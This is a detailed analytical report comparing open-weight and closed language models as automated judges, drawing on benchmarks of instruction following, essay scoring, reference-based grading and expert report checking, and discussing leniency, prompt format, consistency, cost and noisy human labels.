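This comparison is approximate because the calculation pools all the constraints, whereas the researchers compute F1 for each instruction and then average the scores. The always-pass program would probably score slightly below 0.855 by their method, since F1 falls faster on instructions with many violations than it rises on those with few.

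A rough reconstruction shows what the two F1 scores imply together. Suppose that they came from a single pool of 1,000 constraints, 746 followed and 254 violated. Only one combination of errors then fits each judge's pair of scores:

| Judge | Violations caught, of 254 | Followed constraints wrongly failed, of 746 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans | 172 | 36 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 151 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 137 | 58 |
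| GLM-4.6 | 108 | 45 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 61 | 48 |

The averaging problem makes the exact counts unreliable here too, but the pattern is clear. The judges wrongly fail good responses at similar rates but differ greatly in how many violations they catch. GLM-4.6 is more lenient than GPT-5.1. It wrongly fails fewer constraints but performs worse overall because it misses more violations.

Leniency is especially harmful when a judge's scores are used to rank responses. Under the Pareto rule, the worse response in each pair differs from the better one only in its extra violations. If the judge misses those, the two responses get the same score and can't be ranked.

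### What the checklist itself contributes

The researchers also had the judges compare whole responses in pairs without a checklist, then combined the verdicts into a ranking using Elo, a chess rating system. Every general-purpose judge tested both ways did worse this way than with the checklist. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.270. The checklist narrowed the gap between the two from 0.243 to 0.150, presumably because the judge doesn't have to find the constraints in a long conversation.

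Some of the pairwise gap comes from fifty instructions in which the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. In the labels, the system prompt takes priority. GLM-4.6's reasoning favored the user's request because it was later and more specific. Its tau on these instructions was −0.568, meaning it usually ranked the responses backwards. Gemini-3-Flash's tau was only 0.161. With the checklist, a judge doesn't have to decide which request takes priority, because the checklist includes only the constraints that count.

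More computation helped GLM-4.6, the better open judge. Its score dropped from 0.422 to 0.284 with its reasoning mode switched off. When it judged everything five times and took the majority verdict, its score rose to 0.484, closing more than half of the gap to GPT-5.1's single run. Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting (0.285 to 0.296), which suggests that it makes the same mistakes every time.

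How much these differences matter depends on how the judges are used. In a further experiment, judges used checklists to pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The responses Gemini-3-Flash picked followed 85.1% of their constraints, compared with 81.7% for GLM-4.6 and 80.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the weakest judges in the ranking test. A large lead in tau corresponded to a lead of only a few points in the quality of the chosen responses.

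### RubricEval and its different order

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tested judges on 3,486 checks. For each one, the judge receives an instruction, a response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. People wrote or verified all the criteria. The responses came unaltered from nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the failures occurred naturally.

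Models, not people, supplied the labels, in three stages:

1. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2) judged all the criteria for a response in one pass. The researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
2. The same models judged the remaining criteria one at a time and explained their verdicts. If they now agreed, the item joined the easy set, which has 2,034 items.
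3. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and the open DeepSeek-R1 read the explanations and decided. If those two agreed, the item joined the hard set, which has 1,452 items. Otherwise it was dropped.

The hard set produced this order, measured by balanced accuracy in percent:

| Judge | Access | Hard set | Role in building the test |
|---|---|---:|---|
| o3 | closed | 84.8 | settled labels |
| Gemini-3-Pro | closed | 83.0 | none |
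| Gemini-3-Flash | closed | 79.9 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 75.9 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 73.6 | settled labels |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 72.3 | none |
| o3-mini | closed | 70.2 | none |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 63.9 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 63.1 | selected items |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 59.2 | experimental version selected items |
| GPT-4o | closed | 56.0 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 55.7 | selected items |

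Open and closed judges are mixed throughout the ranking. The open gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, beat five of the eight closed models. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing.

Much of the apparent conflict with *IF-RewardBench* comes from the choice of judges. *IF-RewardBench* did not test any gpt-oss or Claude models as judges, so it neither supports nor contradicts their scores here. It shares four judges with RubricEval's hard set, and both tests rank them in the same order: Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly behind GPT-5.1. RubricEval adds gpt-oss, a strong open judge that *IF-RewardBench* left out.

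The way the researchers selected items explains some of the low scores. The four selecting models were still split on every hard item after the second stage, so at least one was wrong each time, and their average accuracy in that round could not have exceeded 75%. Similar filtering lowered ChatGPT's score on LLMBar. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.7% is therefore poor evidence that it is a bad judge in general, and the same goes for GPT-4.1 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-V3.2. The filter did not directly affect GPT-5.1 or gpt-oss-120b, although a model that tends to make the same errors as GPT-4.1 would also lose points.

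Another doubt is that o3 helped settle the labels and then came first. Two human annotators checked 160 items from the whole test and agreed with the labels on 85% of them. On a separate set of disputed items, the labelling procedure matched human verdicts 85.4% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85% on the hard set, and o3's 84.8% may be partly due to label errors it introduced. However, DeepSeek-R1 also helped settle the labels and scored 73.6%, while Gemini-3-Pro had no part in them and came within two points of o3.

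It is harder to rule out that gpt-oss-120b benefited, because OpenAI built both it and o3 as reasoning models and they may share some errors. Pan and colleagues did not test this, and settling it would require a hard set labelled by humans. Averaging does not explain gpt-oss-120b's lead over GPT-5.1, however. The overall score gives equal weight to four kinds of instruction, although one kind, in which constraints depend on each other, has only 110 of the 1,452 items. gpt-oss-120b trails GPT-5.1 by 13 points on that kind and leads by 8 to 10 points on the other three. Weighting every item equally would widen its overall lead from under 4 points to almost 8.

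Two open models scored highest on the easy set, Qwen3-235B with 89.9% and gpt-oss-120b with 89.6%. The only closed judges tested on it were o3-mini (87.2%) and GPT-4o (84.4%), both old by then. Model generation mattered here too. Qwen3-8B scored 81.7%, compared with 65.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model of about the same size.

### One check at a time

IF-RewardBench puts the whole checklist into one prompt, while RubricEval uses a separate prompt for each criterion. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on a sample of their items, with the judges explaining each verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged criteria separately and 70.4% when it judged them all together. The open Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%, respectively.

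Checking each criterion separately requires one model call per criterion. For these two judges, it made more difference than the choice of model. The open model, checking one criterion at a time, scored 7 points higher than the closed model with a full checklist. Asking for an explanation before the verdict added another 7 to 9 points in both formats.

The prompt format also affects how much judges disagree about the same text. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B score one set of responses by Qwen2.5-7B. The set's score ranged from 55% under GPT-5.1 to 80% under GPT-4o with a full checklist and no explanations, but only from 62% to 74% with separate checks and explanations. Readers therefore need to know the judge and its prompt format to interpret a published score for instruction following.

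### What rewording and reordering do to verdicts

Lee and colleagues examined whether a judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. MCJudgeBench has only 141 instructions, with 653 constraints in total, and one response to each instruction from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Human annotators labelled 555 of the constraints as followed (yes), 65 as broken (no) and 33 as partly followed (partial).

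The researchers varied the test in three ways. They rearranged the grading prompt by changing the order of the constraints, their layout or the order of the prompt's sections. They paraphrased or reorganised the response, and annotators confirmed that all the labels still applied. They also ran the judge five times on the same prompt with randomised output, and counted a constraint as unstable if any verdict differed. The right-hand columns show the share of verdicts that changed between the original and altered versions, and the share of constraints that were unstable.

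| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Prompt rearranged | Response reworded | Five runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | closed | 85.8% | 0.598 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | closed | 82.8% | 0.637 | 6.2% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | closed | 80.9% | 0.616 | 8.6% | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | closed | 85.5% | 0.518 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
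| Qwen3.5-4B | open | 85.3% | 0.529 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 77.0% | 0.441 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 35.4% |

The accuracy column is of little use for choosing a judge, because always answering "yes" would be right on 555 of 653 constraints (85.0%), and only three of the eleven set-ups in the study did better. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, is more informative. Always answering "yes" gives a macro-F1 of about 0.306, and the order of the judges changes under this measure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 moving to first. Most judges were again lenient, marking partly followed constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

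Rearranging the prompt changed between 3% and 11% of readable verdicts, and rewording the response changed between 4% and 8%. Open judges were not unusually sensitive to either, and Qwen3.5-4B changed the fewest verdicts when the response was reworded. For most judges, 40% to 60% of the changes that affected correctness turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the rest did the reverse. These changes partly cancel out, so an average over hundreds of constraints will move less than the individual verdicts.

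The open judges were much less consistent across repeated runs, with roughly a quarter to a third of their verdicts unstable. If an evaluator runs such a model once with randomised output, another run is likely to give different verdicts on many constraints. Always using the model's most likely output removes most of this randomness but does not improve accuracy.

Llama 3.2 3B also had trouble giving its verdicts in a readable format. Rearranging the prompt changed 10.5% of its verdicts, or 27.6% if unreadable replies count as changes, so most of these changes were unreadable replies rather than different verdicts.

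The two open models have 3 and 4 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, because the researchers had limited computing power. The results don't show how steady a large open judge would be. Qwen3.5-4B may have had an advantage, since it is from the same family as the model that wrote the responses.

### Judges released in 2026

By December 2026, the judges in *IF-RewardBench* and RubricEval were all about a year old or older. A more recent comparison comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, published in June. It contains 2,458 single checks with human labels. The texts are far longer than in the other tests: research reports of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, and records of coding sessions averaging 49,000. Some checks concern facts or reasoning, so the test is broader than instruction following.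 Balanced accuracy in percent was:

| Judge | Access | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Human annotators | – | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 88.9 | 77.1 |
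| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best closed judge led the best open one by 2.5 points on reports and 5.1 on coding sessions. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on reports. Both gaps are much smaller than the one in *IF-RewardBench*, but the two tests share only one judge, the weak Llama-3.1-8B. Newer open models may have caught up, or single checks with clear criteria may be easier for them than a full checklist, but the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

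Peng and colleagues found further signs that the format matters. When a prompt about a coding session contained four or five criteria, every judge they tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed. They also tried a stricter prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These trials used about 170 coding items, so the figures are imprecise, but the differences are large enough to show that one prompt will not suit every open judge.

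*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for still newer models as of September. In it, 21 judges chose the better response in 807 pairs from *IF-RewardBench*, without a checklist. On 202 of these pairs, Kimi K3 picked the right response 73.8% of the time, Gemma 4 31B 69.3%, Qwen3.5-27B 66.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 53.0%. All four models are open. Each score has a sampling error of about three points, and these percentages can't be compared with the closed judges' tau values. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is surprisingly low given how well the model did on single checks three months earlier, and it may reflect the set-up of the run as much as the model's judgement.

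The pairs are still difficult. On 43.1% of them, at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict sided with the minority. That share was the highest among the 17 datasets that Cao and colleagues used.

Open judges are now good enough for some researchers to rely on. *LexRubric* (June 2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses the open model Qwen3.6-27B as its main judge. The model agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of checks, with a kappa of 0.589.

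In November, Xu and colleagues had three judges (the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the open gpt-oss-120b) score the same responses from 14 models. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. Someone who only wants to know which model follows instructions best would therefore have gotten nearly the same answer from the open judge as from the closed ones. Someone who compares a new score with an old published one needs the original judge, which may no longer be available. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026), a training study from September, had to replace the GPT-4 versions that three checklist benchmarks specified as judges, because OpenAI had deprecated them.

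## Agreement with human ratings on other tasks

Researchers have also compared language model judges with human raters on trivia answers, chat replies, translations, student essays and professional reports. In 2023, closed models agreed with human raters clearly more than open models did. By 2024, large open models matched closed models on several of these tasks, and the clearest remaining gap was between large and small models.

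### Early comparisons

Zheng and colleagues formally introduced the language-model judge in 2023, together with MT-Bench. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts up to 80% of the time, according to Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*. Human agreement was barely higher, at 81% on the 200 MT-Bench pairs that Liu and colleagues later used.

The first broad comparison with open models, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023), tested how well models judge conversation. It covered 28 open models and two closed ones, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, on 12 datasets. Half the datasets contain single replies and the other half whole conversations. The models rated five qualities of each reply or conversation, such as relevance or coherence. The table gives the average Pearson correlation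 between their ratings and the reference ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Judge | Access | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | closed | 0.554 | 0.644 |
| PaLM 2 | closed | 0.541 | 0.605 |
| Tülu 13B | open | 0.444 | 0.564 |
| Chimera 13B | open | 0.428 | 0.567 |
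| LLaMA 13B | open | 0.353 | 0.382 |
| Vicuna 13B | open | 0.296 | 0.415 |

Vicuna, one of the best-known open chatbots of 2023, was a poor judge. Tülu and Vicuna both started from LLaMA 13B but differ in their instruction data. On single replies, Tülu's lead over Vicuna (0.148) was larger than ChatGPT's lead over Tülu (0.110). None of the open models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the study could not test whether a larger one would have matched ChatGPT.

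The comparison also favoured the closed models in two ways. First, the closed models wrote ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five runs. The open models did not reliably produce ratings, so the researchers asked them a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Second, GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings for 38 of the 60 combinations of dataset and quality, because these had no human ratings. ChatGPT comes from the same developer as GPT-4, and their ratings may share some biases.

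With human ratings only, ChatGPT's lead over Tülu on single replies stayed at about 0.12. On whole conversations, it shrank from 0.080 to 0.032, and Tülu scored about the same as PaLM 2 (0.595 and 0.597). But only one of the conversation datasets had human ratings, and its 125 conversations are too few to establish a difference of that size. GPT-4 had the highest average on both kinds of text.

Eval4NLP 2023, a competition to build language-model judges, limited entrants to prompting open models.

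### Marking answers against a reference

Grading is easier when the judge has a correct answer to compare with the response. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses such a task so that disagreement can be attributed to the judge rather than the question. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions. Each judge saw the question, the reference answers and the response, then replied "correct" or "incorrect". Individual human raters agreed with the majority of three raters 98.5% of the time. The 13 judges were two simple text-matching programs, ten open models and one closed model, GPT-4 Turbo.

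Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' average pass rate. To estimate leniency, they assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses. The last column shows the estimated probability that a judge who is guessing marks an answer "correct".

| Judge | Access | Scott's pi | Guesses "correct" |
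|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | open | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | open | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | open | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | open | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The two newer 70-billion-parameter Llamas matched GPT-4 Turbo, though all three were about 0.08 below the human raters' 0.96. GPT-4 Turbo was less lenient, catching 34% of incomplete answers, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI", while Llama 3 70B caught 23%. Leniency also hurt open judges on *IF-RewardBench*.

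A test with a single closed judge is weak evidence about closed judges in general. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 11 closed and 43 open models on 1,994 answers to questions about web pages, technical documents, company reports and similar material. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

A judge had to pass two steps. The first was a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human scores. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a judge that marked every answer 0.3 too low could still correlate perfectly. The second step therefore uses Cohen's kappa. The researchers computed the judge's kappa with each annotator, averaged the three values, and compared the result with the annotators' kappas among themselves, which averaged 0.801:

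z = (κ of the judge − mean κ of the humans) / standard deviation of the humans' κ.

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1, meaning that it agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. These two groups together make up the top tier, and a judge with z below −1 fails.

| Group | Judges | Passed the correlation step | Reached the top tier |
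|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Open, 12 billion parameters or more | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Open, under 12 billion parameters | 14 | 2 | 0 |

All four super-consistent judges were open: Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B. The open models that passed as human-like include Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral's July 2024 model, Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, Qwen3-30B and both gpt-oss models. Among closed models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two light Gemini models passed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat passed the first step but failed the second.

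The best open and closed judges were practically tied, with a kappa of 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.806 for GPT-4.5. The cutoff for the top tier is also rough. Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754, because the researchers recalculated the human average for each group of three annotators and one judge. Another possible problem is that four open models wrote the answers. Three were Llamas or built on Llama, and the fourth was Mixtral 8x22B itself. If judges favour text like their own, this would have helped some of the top open models, though a reference answer leaves less room for favouritism.

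### Twenty datasets at once

Having a reference answer may make open judges look better than they are, since much of the work is then comparison. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) covered a far wider range of tasks in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets that together contain over 70,000 human-rated items, including translations, summaries, recipes, dialogue, logical arguments and toxic messages. They tested nine open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, mostly with the instructions given to the human raters.

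JUDGE-BENCH includes LLMBar, so the same judges can be compared on instruction following and on the benchmark's other tasks. The first two columns below give Cohen's kappa for data with category labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The third gives Spearman's rank correlation for data with graded scores. The averages in the second column were calculated for this report from the published results and exclude both parts of LLMBar.

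| Judge | Access | LLMBar, adversarial | 15 other sets of category labels | 15 sets of graded scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | closed | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | open | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

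GPT-4o led Mistral 7B by 0.78 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but by only 0.06 on the other category labels. Some of this contrast arises because no judge did well on several of the other sets, which brings the averages closer together. On conversations rated for safety, for example, nearly every judge had a kappa around or below zero. But the gap with GPT-4o was also small for some open models on factual consistency in summaries, where judges had to spot unsupported claims and did well: GPT-4o scored 0.72, Llama 3.1 70B 0.70 and Mixtral 8x7B 0.68. Mixtral 8x7B was almost useless on the adversarial pairs, however. Judging whether responses followed instructions was unusually hard for the open models of 2024.

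GPT-4o had a larger advantage on graded scores, beating Llama 3.1 70B on ten of the 15 sets, tying on one and losing on four. Its lead was widest on English-to-German news translation from 2020, where its correlation was 0.63, against 0.51 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.37 for Llama 3.1 70B. All the judges did poorly on the 2023 translation sets, with no correlation above 0.23.

GPT-4o lost by a wide margin only on summaries from the SummEval dataset, scoring 0.35 to Mixtral 8x22B's 0.54. On that dataset, 13% of GPT-4o's replies were unusable, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random ones, so formatting or refusals may account for part of the loss. On medical safety questions, only 35% of GPT-4o's replies were usable.

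Chain-of-thought prompting, example judgements and reworded prompts did not consistently improve agreement with human ratings. Agreement depended more on the task than on any of these changes or on which of the top four judges was used. GPT-4o's scores ranged from −0.24 on the safety of conversations to 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs.

### Essay scoring

Essays have no reference answer, but examiners have detailed rubrics and long experience using them. Oketch and colleagues had nine models score about 15,000 essays by school students and learners of English, then compared the scores with the human examiners' scores. They ran most models twice, once with only the task and rubric, and once with three scored essays as examples. All scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so an average error of 0.16 is 16% of the scale.

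| Judge | Access | Correlation, no examples | Correlation, three examples | Average error, three examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | closed | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.309 | 0.580 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.251 | 0.443 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 0.504 | 0.548 | 0.168 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 0.525 | 0.441 | 0.188 |
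| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.193 |
| Llama 2 70B | open | 0.049 | 0.203 | 0.226 |

Without examples, GPT-4 led the best open judge by 0.07. With examples, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 matched GPT-4, and Qwen2.5 had the smallest average error. However, examples lowered the correlations of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, so adding them by default is risky. At January 2025 prices, Llama 3 cost as little as 1/37 as much as GPT-4.

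Oketch and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When given examples, every judge had a kappa between 0.94 and 0.97, including Llama 2, whose correlation was 0.203. These figures are hard to trust because quadratic weighted kappa cannot exceed the Pearson correlation for a single set of scores, so the two measures must come from different versions of the scores. The original scales run from 0–3 for some essays to 0–60 for others, and pooling them would give a high kappa to any judge that just stayed on the right scale for each essay.

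A judge can be accurate on average and still unfairly mark one group down. For the essays by learners of English, the researchers compared scoring errors between writers aged 25 or under and older writers, and between Asian and non-Asian writers. The errors differed little between groups for argumentative essays and letters, but for commentaries and suggestions, some judges' errors differed by up to 5%. Open judges were no worse than closed ones, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar patterns of error. The groups are very broad, so these results could miss unfair scoring of smaller groups within them.

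The judges then scored essays written by other models. GPT-4 gave human essays an average of 0.54 and the models' essays between 0.66 and 0.79. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also mostly gave higher scores to model-written essays. No human examiner scored those essays, so they may have been better than the human ones.

### Professional reports and the price of a judge

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, October 2025) sets a harder task. Specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 assignments of the kind they might give a junior colleague, with 15 to 60 criteria for each. They checked reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 against every criterion. As in *RubricEval*, the judge sees a report and one criterion and answers yes or no. When further specialists repeated some of the checks, agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several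 raters) of 0.912.

The overall score is macro-F1 minus a penalty for favouritism. To calculate the penalty, Wang and colleagues subtracted the experts' pass rate from the judge's for each of the three report writers, then took the difference between the largest and smallest results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was higher than the experts' by 3.1 points for o3, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.1 for Grok 4, so its penalty is 1.0. A judge that overrates all three writers equally gets no penalty, because this doesn't change their ranking.

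| Judge | Access | Macro-F1 | Penalty | Overall | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | open | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | closed | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | open | 77.3 | 0.6 | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | open | 77.3 | 0.7 | 76.6 | $2.94 |
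| GPT-5, low effort | closed | 78.1 | 1.8 | 76.3 | $11.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | open | 77.6 | 2.4 | 75.2 | $0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 73.2 | 10.1 | 63.1 | $0.09 |

With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.5 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 1% of the cost. A mixed-effort version, which used high effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for the rest, tied with Gemini. The researchers chose this split after seeing which effort level worked better for each, then reported the score on the same data, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

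Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an expensive baseline for comparing costs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did practically as well for a fifth of the price, so a user could have saved most of the money by switching to another Google model. The mixed-effort open judge was about 11 times cheaper than Flash. All these prices are from 2025 and exclude discounts for repeated input, which would make some judges considerably cheaper.

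The penalty matters most for small judges. Llama 3.1 8B was only 6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on macro-F1, but its pass rate was 6.1 points higher than the experts' for DeepSeek-R1's reports and 4.0 points lower for o3's. Together, these errors shift a comparison of the two models by about ten points in DeepSeek-R1's favour.

### Size and family

Size had much the same effect in closed families as in open ones. On ProfBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano scored 54.1 overall, the larger GPT-4.1 mini 74.9, and the full GPT-4.1 75.4. Llama 3.1 scored 63.1 at 8 billion parameters, 70.7 at 70 billion and 71.6 at 405 billion. In both families, the first increase in size brought a large gain and the second very little. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest closed judge, scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.1, higher than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

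A similar plateau appears in *Judge's Verdict*, where Llama 3 70B had a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 4 Maverick failed there, although the smaller Llama 4 Scout passed. On the trivia questions, Llama 2 13B beat Llama 2 70B. Above roughly 30 billion parameters, a model's family and generation predicted its agreement with people better than its size did, and whether it was open or closed predicted very little.

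*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) is the widest test of small and medium open judges. It began with 37 models and 534 items. For most items, the judge decides whether a model's answer is harmful, illegal, revealing of personal data or damaging to a brand. Biskupski and Kleber removed models in stages, including seven because fewer than 90% of their replies contained readable output in the requested format. Nearly all of these seven had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

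Twelve models reached the final round, eight of them open. GPT-4o was best, with an F1 of 0.96. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well, as did Qwen2.5 at 14 billion. The larger judges benefited from prompts with worked reasoning, whereas most of the smaller ones did better with simpler prompts. Thakur and colleagues had found the same on trivia questions, where detailed guidelines slightly helped the best three judges and made the others agree less with people.

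The selection was not entirely even-handed. Gemini 1.5 Pro often produced faulty formatting, and Biskupski and Kleber made their parser more forgiving to avoid losing such a prominent model so early. They also set a lower accuracy threshold for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Closed access caused a different problem, because OpenAI's content filters blocked so many of the harmful texts that the researchers had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini. The open Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused such texts as well, but no outside filter blocked them.

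All twelve finalists date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study is newer than its judges.

### When human raters disagree

Human ratings are a reliable standard only where raters agree. In JUDGE-BENCH, they often agreed little. Bavaresco and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.59 for the plausibility of replies in written dialogue, 0.41 for recipes, 0.11 for news summaries and 0.08 for one set of chat replies.

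Noisy human ratings shrink the measured differences between judges. Suppose one judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with the true quality of the texts and another's at 0.7. If only a quarter of the variation in the human ratings reflects true quality and the rest is random, the noise multiplies both correlations by √0.25, or 0.5, giving measured values of 0.45 and 0.35. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A small gap between an open and a closed judge on such data may therefore mean only that the ratings were too noisy to separate them.

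Pooling the ratings reduces the noise but can make a judge look more accurate than the individual raters. Suppose three people grade responses as pass or fail, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, and the majority verdict of all three will be right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, and errs independently, will agree with the majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88% of responses. A paper could then report that the judge agrees with humans more than humans agree with each other, even though it is exactly as accurate as each person. A fairer baseline would be how often one person agrees with the majority verdict of three others.

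Bavaresco and colleagues avoid most of this by comparing individual raters, as well as models, with the pooled ratings. GPT-4o still scored above the human figure on recipes, 0.78 to 0.65. That comparison is based on 52 recipes, and the researchers warn that their human figures are estimates that a model may exceed by chance.

The second step of *Judge's Verdict* compares the judge with each annotator separately, so pooling can't explain its super-consistent judges, but greater accuracy could. In the example above, a judge that was always right would agree with each person 90% of the time, more than the 82% of the time that people agree with each other. Han and colleagues point out that a super-consistent judge may instead follow the most common view and ignore subtleties that divide careful readers, but they leave the question open. Each judge's score was also the average of two runs, which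 removes some random error that remains in a single human score.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. On JUDGE-BENCH's graded data, all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, though they call this speculative. A judge that agrees well with crowd workers may agree less with specialists.

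One person labelled every item in Biskupski and Kleber's study, so it could not measure disagreement between human raters. The researchers also assessed the judges' explanations and rated up to 98% of those by GPT-4o and the open QwQ 32B as high quality. In the few cases they marked as insufficient, the judge's interpretation of the task differed from the annotator's but was not necessarily wrong. At an F1 of 0.96, such differences could account for a good part of the remaining errors.

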